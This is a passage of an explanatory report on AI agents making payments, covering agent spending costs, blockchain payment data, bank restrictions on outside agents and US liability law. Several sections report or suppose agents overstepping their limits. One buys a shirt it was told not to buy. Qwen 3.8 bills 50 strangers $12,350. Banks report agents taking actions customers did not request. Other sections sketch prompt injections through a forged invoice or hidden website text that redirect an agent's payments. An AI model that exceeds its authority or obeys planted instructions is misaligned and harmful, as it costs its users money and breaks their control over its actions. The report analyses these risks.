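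METR also compared the agents with people by estimating each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person with the same money would achieve as much. Above that budget, the agent is worse value than a human researcher. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,000, with significant improvements from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. This measure is more useful than a time horizon to an owner deciding how much to let an agent spend, but the result comes from six runs on one problem. The human figures are based on interviews with two contributors and rough estimates by a language model.

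### Limits after the bill arrives

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost $1,000. His account charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out, so his spending in effect had no cap. Many of his staff have limits and must ask for more. Jenkins blames much of the waste on the agent's mistakes, but he also admits to encouraging it to pursue approaches that he later abandoned.

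In a much bigger overrun, Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on routine coding by Claude, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). Approving each action for that long would have been impractical, but a monthly cap could have stopped the spending early.

Uber encouraged heavy use of AI, used up its annual AI budget in four months, and then capped spending. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that employees may spend $1,500 a month on each coding tool, and The American Bazaar adds that they can exceed this with permission. Uber limited total spending without requiring approval of individual steps, as the theory of approval predicts for large numbers of small purchases. Amazon Web Services has added budget and time limits to the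 payments its customers' agents can make, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps*.

Spending varies enormously between companies. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites Ramp AI Index research on the businesses that use AI most heavily. The table converts OpenAI's daily figures to a month of 22 working days.

| Who | Computing or AI spending per person per month |
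|---|---|
| OpenAI, 90th percentile, August | over $154,000 |
| OpenAI, median, October | $52,800 |
| OpenAI, median, August | over $13,200 |
| Ramp's heaviest users of AI, average | about $7,500 |
| Uber's cap for one coding tool | $1,500 |

The median OpenAI researcher would reach Uber's monthly cap about five hours into an eight-hour day. OpenAI's figures are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary employers will pay for, at least at current prices.

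Overruns seem to be common. Lichtenberg cites a survey by WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. WitnessAI sells tools for controlling companies' use of AI, so it benefits from such a finding. The term "AI projects" also covers much more than agents.

### What blockchain records count

Payments on a public blockchain are the most open record of agents' purchases because anyone can read them. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis on x402, a protocol that software uses to make tiny payments. By September 2026, x402 had carried more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million. About 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The largest category of purchases was the use of AI models.

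The average payment was about 30 cents, well above the typical one. Even if every payment in the 87% had been for ten cents, they would account for less than a third of the money. Most of the money therefore moved in the other 13%, which were larger payments, and we can learn very little about those from the count of 165 million.

It is also unclear how many of the payers are agents. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a site that tracks agent payments, found 39,843 addresses that had ever paid. About half had paid only once, as one would expect from people trying out a new system. 446 addresses made 87% of the payments. They might belong to busy services, or to operators who pay themselves to make a service look popular. ASPERN could identify only 584 of the payers as particular agents.

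x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) tried to match payments with known sellers. Over 30 days on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, it could trace $32,900 to sellers in its catalogue. A separate, unverified third-party figure puts the total that x402 payment processors handled at about $1.24 million. It would be wrong to conclude that the other 97% is artificial, because a real seller may simply be missing from the catalogue, and x402intel presents its own figure as a minimum. The amount of testing and self-payment remains unknown. Researchers who counted 136.7 million payments on Base also warned that their classifications don't establish the payer's intent, and the totals are little evidence that anyone delivered a service, EconoTimes reports.

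Even if all the reported payments were real purchases, the amounts would be small. At list prices, $1.24 million would pay for the computing that 23 median OpenAI researchers use in a month. But blockchain records leave out card payments, including all purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Card networks keep those records private, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish.

### What firms and users say

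Surveys can cover the instructions behind a payment, which a ledger doesn't record. In 2024 Britain's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed financial firms about AI. Gong reports that 75% of the firms already used it and another 10% planned to within three years. Of the uses that firms reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

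The regulators' survey covered AI in general, so a program that flags suspicious card payments could count the same as an agent with a bank account. It also predates ChatGPT Wallet and PayBox. Firms may have wanted to reassure the regulators that people were in control. Still, the answers suggest that many firms had automated part of a decision and left the rest to people, like an owner who sets a limit and requires approval for anything above it.

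People can value agents highly and still supervise them closely. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to its best agents. The median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI. Yet OpenAI's logs show that people frequently intervene in long tasks. How much people say agents are worth is therefore weak evidence of how much they will let agents decide. This also applies to the Project Deal participants who said they would pay for an agent to trade for them.

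Another problem with asking consumers whether they would let an agent buy without approval is that few have used one that can. Their answers might change after a month of good purchases or a single bad one. A useful question would at least specify the amount and whether the purchase is refundable, since someone might delegate a $40 reorder but not a $960 hotel booking.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret when the product gives users no choice. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Agent required users to approve purchases, and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. The agent's purchase records would have shown approval every time, even if every user had wanted to skip it.

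## Reported cases of agents moving money wrongly or on their own account

Reports of individual cases can help explain how an agent's payment went wrong because they sometimes link the payment to the instruction behind it, which usage records rarely do. The most prominent recent reports come from American banks, which began speaking publicly in October 2026 about agents logging in to customers' accounts.

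### The restrictions of October 2026

In September, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send e-mails and book travel. Users can also connect their bank accounts through the financial technology company Plaid, so that Muse can see their balances and transactions and give advice.

On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank wouldn't let "just any outside agent" into its systems, because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. "You don't want rogue agents," he said, according to a Fortune article of the same name (Hong, 2026). A spokesperson added that JPMorgan turns away agents that it catches logging in with a customer's credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which pass account data from banks to other apps. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let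 AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the bank is also working on a safer way for agents to get access.

Other firms announced similar policies within days. The table draws on Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), the Chinese news report *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (财联社, 2026), and Axios.

| Firm | Restriction | Who disclosed it | What the firm allows or plans |
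|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in with customers' credentials | Its executives and a spokesperson | Data sharing through open banking providers |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in for clients | Its chief executive, Rick Wurster | A planned connection for reading balances and research, but not for transfers |
| Citigroup | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions on its platforms | The bank | Read-only access through certain providers |
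| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits | The bank, on CNBC | Payments that a person approves, once it has settled who is liable |
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun blocking outside agents | Unnamed sources, to Axios | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | None reported in October, though Axios named it among banks trying to contain the risk | Unnamed sources, to Axios | Outside agents at the customer's own risk, under terms in force from 24 November |

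Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). That is very few attempts for a broker with $13.3 trillion in client assets, although Schwab can count only the agents it recognises.

Banks also have a commercial reason to stop outside agents from moving money, so their restrictions are a poor measure of how dangerous agents are. In September Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants could drain banks of cheap deposits by constantly moving customers' money to wherever it earns most. American checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%. Over a year, the garden-tool firm's $8,000 would earn $8 at the first rate and $264 to $400 at the others. The chief executive of Wells Fargo considers the fear greatly exaggerated,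 since customers can already switch quickly online. But Albu reports that lenders have raised the issue with regulators, and PYMNTS notes that JPMorgan is building its own cash-moving service.

Some financial firms now let AI agents trade or spend money for customers. In August the German bank Scalable Capital let ChatGPT, Claude and Grok place trades for its customers. Customers have to approve each trade, and the assistants can't withdraw money. In May the American broker Robinhood launched trading by agents and a credit card for agents, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

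### Why a shared password gives an agent full authority

A password proves only that whoever is logging in knows it. Once the bank accepts it, that person or agent can usually do anything the customer can, such as pay new recipients, move savings and change the address for alerts. Some banks also ask for a one-time code, but an agent that can read the customer's messages may be able to enter that too.

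Suppose the garden-tool firm has $40,000 in its account. The owner gives an agent the login and tells it to spend at most $8,000 on the trade fair. The limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and the bank never sees it. If the agent follows an instruction planted in a forged invoice to send $30,000 to a new supplier, the bank will check the transfer against its own limits and fraud rules, but not against the owner's limit. If the agent had a payment token restricted to $8,000 instead of the login, the same attack could take no more than that.

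A shared password is also hard to revoke, because changing it cuts off every other person and program that uses it. When a bank issues a separate credential to each agent, it can cancel one without affecting the rest, and can give an agent read-only access. Schwab's planned connection would work roughly this way.

Customers who share a password with an agent may only want it to add up their spending, not to pay for things unasked. PYMNTS found in its own research that 37% of heavy AI users already treat AI as their main tool for managing money, but also that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase. Agents' logins are good evidence that people give them access, but much weaker evidence that people let them make financial decisions.

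### What Axios reported and what the banks confirmed

On 22 October Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that major banks had detected unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts. The banks mostly hadn't agreed to this access, but the customers generally had, and had supplied their logins in breach of most banks' rules. More seriously, Mills' sources said that some agents had phoned call centres or appeared to take actions that the customer hadn't asked for.

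JPMorgan and Schwab have said publicly that they block agents that use customers' credentials, so there is little doubt that agents try to log in to customers' accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills said that many cases would simply involve customers giving a username or password to an agent the bank hadn't vetted.

The claim that agents exceeded their instructions comes from unnamed sources. The Axios article doesn't describe a particular transfer, give an amount or report that any customer lost money. According to EconoTimes, Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report, and Axios named several banks without saying that each had confirmed an incident. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't necessarily contradict the report, since an agent that logs in with its owner's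 permission breaks the bank's rules without being rogue.

The banks may not know either. One executive told Mills that it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got in by itself. For example, a bank might see the garden-tool firm's agent move $1,900 out of savings at 2 a.m. and send it to a company the firm has never paid. The transfer looks alarming, but the owner may have told the agent to pay for the furniture as soon as the supplier confirmed the order. Likewise, an agent told to get a bank fee refunded might sensibly phone the call centre. Nobody can tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions without seeing those instructions.

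Criminals also use agents, which makes an unfamiliar agent harder to trust. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note about a campaign in which three agents allegedly worked together to break into at least 27 organisations, and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. The agents apparently did what their users wanted. A bank that sees software log in with valid details therefore has to consider that those details may be stolen.

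Meta and the customer service company Sierra are developing a standard, Poppy, that would let an agent identify itself and get the customer's permission. This would help a bank distinguish customers' agents from intruders. The bank would also need to know the limits the customer had set, as in an AP2 mandate, to tell whether an agent had exceeded them.

In November, six banks, including Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, moved to limit their responsibility for what outside agents do, according to Mark (2026) in *Banks warn customers*, a blog post based on a TechCrunch report. If an agent exposes a customer's login and a thief uses it, Citi may treat the thief's transfers as authorised. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that the banks' warnings also cover agents' mistakes. California is examining whether the banks are unfairly shifting these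 losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

If the terms hold, they give owners a reason to go back to approving payments. Under the earlier assumptions, 2% of purchases are bad and a check catches 80% of those. If a bank refunded 90% of the loss on a bad $3,600 payment, the owner would risk only $360, and a check would save $5.76 on average, less than the $21 cost of waiting overnight. Without any refund, the check would save $57.60, which is more than the wait costs. Owners could therefore give agents less freedom to pay even as the agents became more capable.

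### Four ways a payment can go wrong

A wrong payment can have at least four causes. The agent may misread its instruction, have false or incomplete information, fall for someone's manipulation, or go too far in pursuing its goal. If the garden-tool firm's agent pays $1,900 for furniture that nobody wanted, it may have taken "get a quote" to mean "place an order", or not known that the firm still owned last year's furniture. It may have believed a forged e-mail from the organiser. Or it may have ignored an instruction to wait in order to get the supplier's discount for paying that day.

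The best-documented cases come from trials with real money, where researchers or journalists could see both the instruction and the result.

| Cause | Instruction and permission | What the agent did | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Trade for an employee, with $100 and no approval (Project Deal) | Bought a snowboard identical to one the employee owned | Not reported | No refund reported |
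| Mistaken fact | Run a café and order its supplies (Mona) | Ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove | Not reported | No refund reported |
| Manipulation | Run a vending machine with $1,000, buying items of up to $80 unasked (*Wall Street Journal*) | Set prices to zero and gave away a PlayStation, wine and a fish | Over $1,000 in debt | Staff returned the PlayStation |
| Overreach | Make as much money as possible in 72 hours, with $300 (Qwen 3.8) | Sent invoices to 50 strangers who had ordered nothing | $12,350 billed | Staff cancelled every invoice |

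None of these cases clearly involves a misread instruction. The snowboard case comes closest, but the agent had understood its owner's taste. Misreadings may be common but go unreported, because an owner who receives the wrong item will often blame the wording of the request and return it.

The causes can also overlap. When the software executive Branden Jenkins spent $1,000 on a weekend of coding, both the agent's mistakes and his own abandoned ideas added to the bill. This is one of the few cases in which the principal was running an ordinary business rather than an experiment.

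Each cause needs a different safeguard. Better records would have helped Mona, as cost data probably helped Claudius in Project Vend. A list of approved recipients blocks payment of many forged invoices, but it doesn't stop a customer from talking an agent into giving away its stock. A spending cap would have done little to restrain Qwen 3.8, which was asking for money rather than spending it. An owner who reads each order carefully before approving it could catch all four kinds of mistaken purchase in the furniture example, but only if they know about last year's furniture and look closely enough at the e-mail to doubt it.

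Recovering the money depends more on how soon someone notices and how the agent paid than on the cause. The newspaper's staff could return a PlayStation, but not wine that colleagues had drunk. Qwen 3.8's invoices were easy to cancel because they were only demands for payment. A stablecoin transfer usually cannot be recovered unless the recipient agrees to return it.

### Agents that hold their own money

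In all these cases, a person or company had supplied the money and could take back control. Chandler Fang, founder of the software company T54, told Fortune (2026) that transactions with a person in the loop get all the attention, while "agent-autonomous" ones need separate treatment. Fang thinks the financial system can currently handle them only by passing all liability back to a human. T54 has published a standard for such transactions, so it benefits if people think the existing system is inadequate.

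An agent acting on its own account doesn't need a bank if it uses cryptocurrency. Anyone with a copy of the wallet's private key, a secret number, can sign a transfer. If the garden-tool firm's agent had its own wallet, its independence would depend on three facts.

The most important question about an agent's wallet is who else has the key. An agent's software typically runs on a server that a person rents, and that person can usually read a key stored there, then spend the money or move it to another wallet. The owner can also use a wallet that requires signatures from both the agent and a person, but then a person must approve each purchase.

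Someone may also be able to stop the agent without touching the wallet, by switching off the server or cancelling the account with the model's developer. If only the agent had the key, switching it off could make its money inaccessible, so an operator has a good reason to keep a copy of the key.

The hardest thing to establish is who chose the purchase. A blockchain records that someone used the right key, but the entry looks the same whether the agent or its operator signed. Even a log of the agent's request may mislead. An operator who wants to buy a certain token could ask the agent for ideas twenty times and let it carry out only the one that names that token. The operator would then have made the decision, even though the agent proposed the purchase. An investigator would need the complete logs, including the proposals that were not carried out.

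Operators can profit from making an agent look independent, because an agent that seems to trade for itself attracts attention and perhaps buyers for a token it promotes. The agent's own account is no more reliable than the operator's. For example, the agent Luna claimed to own a shop that Andon Labs had leased.

None of the agents in the real-money trials has clearly covered its running costs by selling to customers. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents earned nothing from customers, and on many days in November Mona's café took in no more than its computing bill. Claudius made weekly profits from October 2025, but it is unclear whether they would have covered the cost of running the model. In the trading contest Alpha Arena, Qwen3 Max's gain of $2,231 may well have exceeded its computing bill. But most of the other contestants lost heavily, so an agent that traded to pay its running costs could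 easily run out of money.

The cost of computing may not be the main obstacle to making a profit. Suppose an agent sells garden tools and keeps $12 on each sale after paying for the goods and delivery. Bottleneck Labs' agents each used about $400 of computing in three days, and at that rate the agent would need 34 sales in three days to break even. The five businesses that Claude Fable 5.2 ran for Andon Labs made 11 sales between them in 77 hours. But GPT-6 Sol used only $104 of computing to run a vending machine for a simulated year. An agent that used that little could cover its computing with nine sales a year. It would still have to find nine customers without spending more on advertising than it earned, which none of Andon Labs' 15 online businesses managed in their first 77 hours.

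### How often payments go wrong

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible, and it can reveal a weakness nobody had considered. But cases alone can't give an error rate, which also requires the total number of payments. Fifty bad transfers would be an alarming error rate of 0.5% if agents had made 10,000 payments, but only one in a million if they had made 50 million.

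The cases that become public are also unusual ones. A story about a live fish is more likely to be published than one about an agent that paid $40 too much for a table. The agent's owner may never notice the overpayment, just as people with the weaker agent in Project Deal didn't seem to notice their worse prices. Published cases may therefore make agents' mistakes look more bizarre than they are and miss the most common kind, a slightly poor purchase.

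Surveys of banks don't count these cases. In a survey by the security company Darwinium, cited by Digital Transactions (2026), 55% of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders reported legitimate agent activity connected with actions on customers' accounts. That figure counts each respondent once, however many agents their company had seen, so it doesn't measure the number of payments. It also covers only legitimate activity, not errors.

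Banks could produce much better figures if agents identified themselves when they logged in. A bank could then compare refunds, disputes and reversals on agents' purchases with those on customers' own purchases of similar size. Blocking agents may slow this down, because it gives customers who still want to use one a reason to choose software that passes for a person.

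## Laws and contracts on who is bound and who bears the loss

American law lets an AI agent commit its principal to a purchase that no person has reviewed. The law is much less clear about who pays for a bad purchase. Shops and airlines have some power to turn agents away before a purchase.

### How software can bind its owner

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that acts for a principal, owes the principal duties and can make contracts that bind the principal. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, argues that AI systems lack the capacity to be one, according to Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports the law firm Gamma Law's conclusion that under current US law an AI wallet can't own property, owe money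 or be liable for damages. If an AI agent orders furniture and the bill goes unpaid, the supplier has to pursue a person or a company. The same applies to an own-account agent, although the supplier may struggle to find out who is behind it.

An order placed by an AI agent is usually a valid contract. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under its section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (West Virginia Legislature, *Automated transaction*). A program can also form one with a person. The Act leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law (PocketLaw, *Automated transaction*).

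The Act treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it. If the garden-tool firm's agent rents a display wall and furniture for $1,900, the firm owes $1,900, just as if the owner had clicked the button. The drafters were thinking of simpler programs, such as one that reorders car parts, but they foresaw software that could act autonomously and expected courts to adapt. The Act leaves out most of the law on cheques and bank transfers, so it can establish that the firm agreed to rent the furniture, but not who bears the loss if the payment goes to the wrong account.

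An employee can commit a firm to a purchase that the firm had forbidden. Suppose the owner tells the office manager to spend no more than $1,900, but has always let the furniture supplier believe that the manager can order anything. If the manager orders $2,300 of furniture, the manager lacks actual authority but has apparent authority, because the owner's conduct gave the supplier good reason to trust the order. The firm has to pay the supplier, and can then try to recover the extra $400 from the manager. A court might well side with the supplier if an AI agent had placed the order. But the firm can't recover $400 from software, so it would have to claim against the company that provides the agent, whose terms of service may rule this out.

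Sellers can be liable for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, and the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

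If the garden-tool firm's sales agent promises a customer a refund, the firm should therefore expect to honour it. The case is less helpful to an owner whose agent buys the wrong thing, because Moffatt had relied on a false statement by the seller, and the owner may have no complaint against the seller.

Better Markets expects courts to hold companies to something close to strict liability for their agents, so that companies pay for harm even if they did not intend or foresee it. This is plausible for a company that uses an agent to deal with its customers. Such a standard is harder to apply when someone shops with ChatGPT, because both the user and OpenAI have put the agent to work.

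### A holiday that is authorised, delivered and wrong

In Wagman's example, an AI agent books a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It chooses non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It then accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's agent removes the checked bags without pointing this out. The family's agent has authority to make every payment, and every merchant supplies exactly what it ordered.

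OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet keep existing card protections, but US card law gives this family little help. The law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit, and the family gave the agent authority to book. Cardholders can also dispute a charge when a merchant fails to deliver what it agreed to, but the airline agreed to fly the family on those dates, and the hotel never claimed to be on the beach.

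If the family paid by debit card or bank transfer, a federal rule called Regulation E limits their loss from an unauthorised transfer. The limit is usually $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss, and $500 for somewhat later reports. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. It generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the means of access, such as a card or password.

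The family probably loses however a court classifies the agent. If the court treats it as the family's tool, then the family made the payments, and if the court compares it to a person, the family gave that person the means to pay.

The family's best chance of a claim depends on what the airline's agent said in its counteroffer. If it said the fare included bags when it didn't, the reasoning in *Moffatt* would support a claim, at least in Canada. If it accurately offered a cheaper fare without bags and the family's agent accepted, the two programs appear to have made a valid contract under section 14. The family would then be in the same position as anyone whose human assistant had failed to read the terms.

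### A broken limit, a shared password and a planted instruction

The holiday agent stayed within its permission to spend, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes one that exceeds it. A user tells the agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. This user has a better argument, because the agent lacked actual authority to buy. But the retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, and only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction. If the user had given the provider standing access to the account weeks earlier, the retailer would have seen no sign of a problem.

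The official commentary on Regulation E is even less favourable to the user. If a consumer gives a family member or co-worker their card and that person exceeds their authority, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. If the rule extends to agents, someone who gives an agent a bank password and a $500 limit would bear the whole loss if it spent $3,000.

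If a payment token has a $500 limit and the network lets a $3,000 charge through, the customer has a good claim against the payment firm, because the firm failed to apply a limit it knew about. The most useful spending cap is therefore one the payment firm can see, since the firm can block charges above it and is easier to hold responsible if it doesn't.

Who bears the loss from a prompt injection may depend on whether the agent or the thief makes the payment. For example, a thief might use hidden text on a fake hotel website to trick a customer's agent and steal $900. If the agent sends the money, the bank can argue that the customer's own tool made an authorised payment, and the customer may lose all $900. If the agent instead reveals the customer's card number and the thief makes the payment, Regulation E probably treats the transfer as unauthorised, because the thief obtained access by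 fraud. The customer might then lose only $50. Payment tokens protect mainly against stolen card numbers, where the law already limits the customer's loss, and are less help when a misled agent pays the thief directly.

The statute behind Regulation E bars contracts from waiving the rights it gives consumers. This could limit the effect of terms like Citigroup's that cover logins exposed by an agent.

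Regulation E covers only personal accounts, so the garden-tool firm can't rely on it. The $50 limit on unauthorised credit-card use applies to most business cards, but for bank transfers the firm depends on state commercial law and its contract with the bank. A business is more likely than a household to delegate a long task with many payments, but the law gives it less protection if the agent goes wrong.

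Better records would help with some of these disputes. On 21 July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require an agent with a user's documented and revocable authority to keep real-time records of its actions for that user. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to find or develop ways to verify that authority. As Fortune points out, the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the retailer's and payment firm's records. In the shirt case, all three could have accurate records and still disagree about who should pay.

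Fortune describes a design that would close the gap. The agent's provider turns the request into limits that other companies' software can enforce, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and the user approves them before the agent starts. The retailer then checks the limits before it accepts an order, much as a payment provider checks a signed mandate under AP2. This would have prevented the shirt purchase, but it wouldn't have found the family a hotel nearer the beach unless they had mentioned that they wanted one.

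### Who should pay for bad judgement

Wagman lists five parties that might bear the loss when an agent spends within its limit but gets the purchase wrong. There are reasons for and against making each one bear it.

| Party | Why it might pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| User | Wrote the instruction and saved the time | Can't inspect or correct the model |
| Agent provider | Can fix an error that affects many users | Can't know about wishes the user never expressed |
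| Merchant | Can offer refunds, and its own agent may have pushed for worse terms | Supplied what it agreed to sell |
| Platform that ranked the options | May have put a poor option first | Didn't choose the option |
| Payment firm | Can refund quickly and block charges that break a known limit | Usually never sees the instruction |

One proposal, which Wagman favours, is to decide in advance which party pays, for example the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose an agent books the wrong dates for one holiday in 200, and each mistake costs $1,200. The average loss is $6 per holiday. The provider could check the booking dates against the request for less than a cent, while the user might spend a dollar's worth of time on the same check, so the provider should pay for wrong dates. But the user can mention the beach in a few seconds, while a provider that asked about every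 possible preference would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The user should therefore pay for the distant hotel, unless the provider could have guessed from the request that a family on a beach holiday would want to be near the beach.

As this last exception shows, the cheapest way to prevent a mistake isn't always obvious. Arguing over what the agent should have guessed could easily cost more than a $40 order. Wagman cites as precedent the card industry's switch to chips, when the party that hadn't adopted the technology became liable for certain counterfeit cards. That rule worked partly because anyone could check whether a shop had a chip reader, but there is no equally simple test for whether a model misread a request.

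A simpler rule would make the provider pay whenever its agent breaks a written condition that software could have checked, such as a date, and make the user pay otherwise. Wagman's example of a useful condition, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", would fit this rule well. But providers would have a reason to keep mandates vague, since they couldn't be liable for unwritten conditions.

Liability also affects who wants to keep requiring the owner's approval for each purchase. Owners have less reason to check orders when someone else bears the loss, but a provider that pays the refunds has a strong reason to require approval. Shifting the loss to providers might therefore increase trust in agents without giving agents more authority.

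Insurance could spread the losses once the law settles who bears them. Its main weakness is that agents built on the same model can fail together. If 1% of a million users lose $200 each in a normal year, claims total $2 million, and an insurer needs $2 from each user before its own costs. If a faulty update raises the share to 5%, claims total $10 million. Insurers use decades of records to price coverage for storms and other disasters that hit many customers at once. Hardly any records exist for agents' purchases, and each new model makes the old ones less useful.

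Wagman also wants a duty of loyalty, like that of brokers and financial advisers to act in their clients' best interest. If a provider such as OpenAI started taking a cut of purchases, its agent might steer users towards the merchants that paid most, which would be hard for users to detect. Wagman therefore calls for independent checks and disclosure of paid influence.

This is a good remedy for conflicts of interest, but it wouldn't prevent honest mistakes, such as Claudius selling metal cubes at a loss. Disloyalty would also be hard to prove from a single purchase, because shopping agents favour some brands and positions on a page for no commercial reason. A regulator could instead run thousands of test purchases, with and without paid placement, and compare the results.

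Hadfield and Koh discuss registering each agent to a person or company as one route to accountability. Registration would help a supplier find out whom to sue, but it wouldn't settle how to divide a loss between the user and the provider. Criminals would also have a reason to avoid registering, and so might some ordinary users whom banks turn away.

Legal personhood for agents, which Hadfield and Koh also discuss, is a weaker solution. Bottleneck Labs gave $300 to Qwen 3.8, which billed strangers $12,350. If those people had paid and the agent had been a legal person, its assets would have covered little of what it owed them, and its operator could have argued that the debt was the agent's. The law could require agents to hold more capital or insurance, but it could require the same of their operators. Companies can already own a wallet and owe money, and a person can set up a company for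 an agent to run. Before creating a new kind of legal person, a legislature would need to explain what it could do that a company with a responsible human director can't.

Wagman doubts that the industry will settle these questions by itself. AI, payment and shopping companies have good reason to agree on common technical standards because they all benefit from them, but each would prefer that someone else pay for losses it might be liable for.

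### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to use an agent

An agent with full authority from its user still needs the shop's permission to use its site. Before the AI company Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told it that its AI products were not permitted to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label its assistant so that Amazon could recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent.

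The central question was whose permission counts, the user's or the platform's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a federal appeals court ruled that Facebook could shut out another company's service even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it. In March 2026 a district court took a similar view of Comet and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Amazon's refusal was likely to matter more than its customers' consent.

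On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the anti-hacking law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court reasoned that it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law.

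Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling fits the idea in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act that an agent is its user's tool. This idea helps users get their agents into online shops, but it also makes it harder to disown what the agents buy. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* reports that the court limited its decision to the facts before it and declined to set broader principles about agents or about liability under other laws.

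The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents either. Ten days after its defeat, Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, from shopping for customers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. If Muse does store them, its position may be closer to that of the service Facebook shut out, and a court could treat it differently from Comet. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

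Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, says that refusing unauthorised software is normal, but that Amazon wouldn't and apparently couldn't stop a human assistant from shopping for someone. However, a human assistant typically serves one household, while Meta runs Muse for all of its users and could collect data on what they buy. This is a stronger reason to restrict what Meta does with the data than to stop customers from using software to shop.

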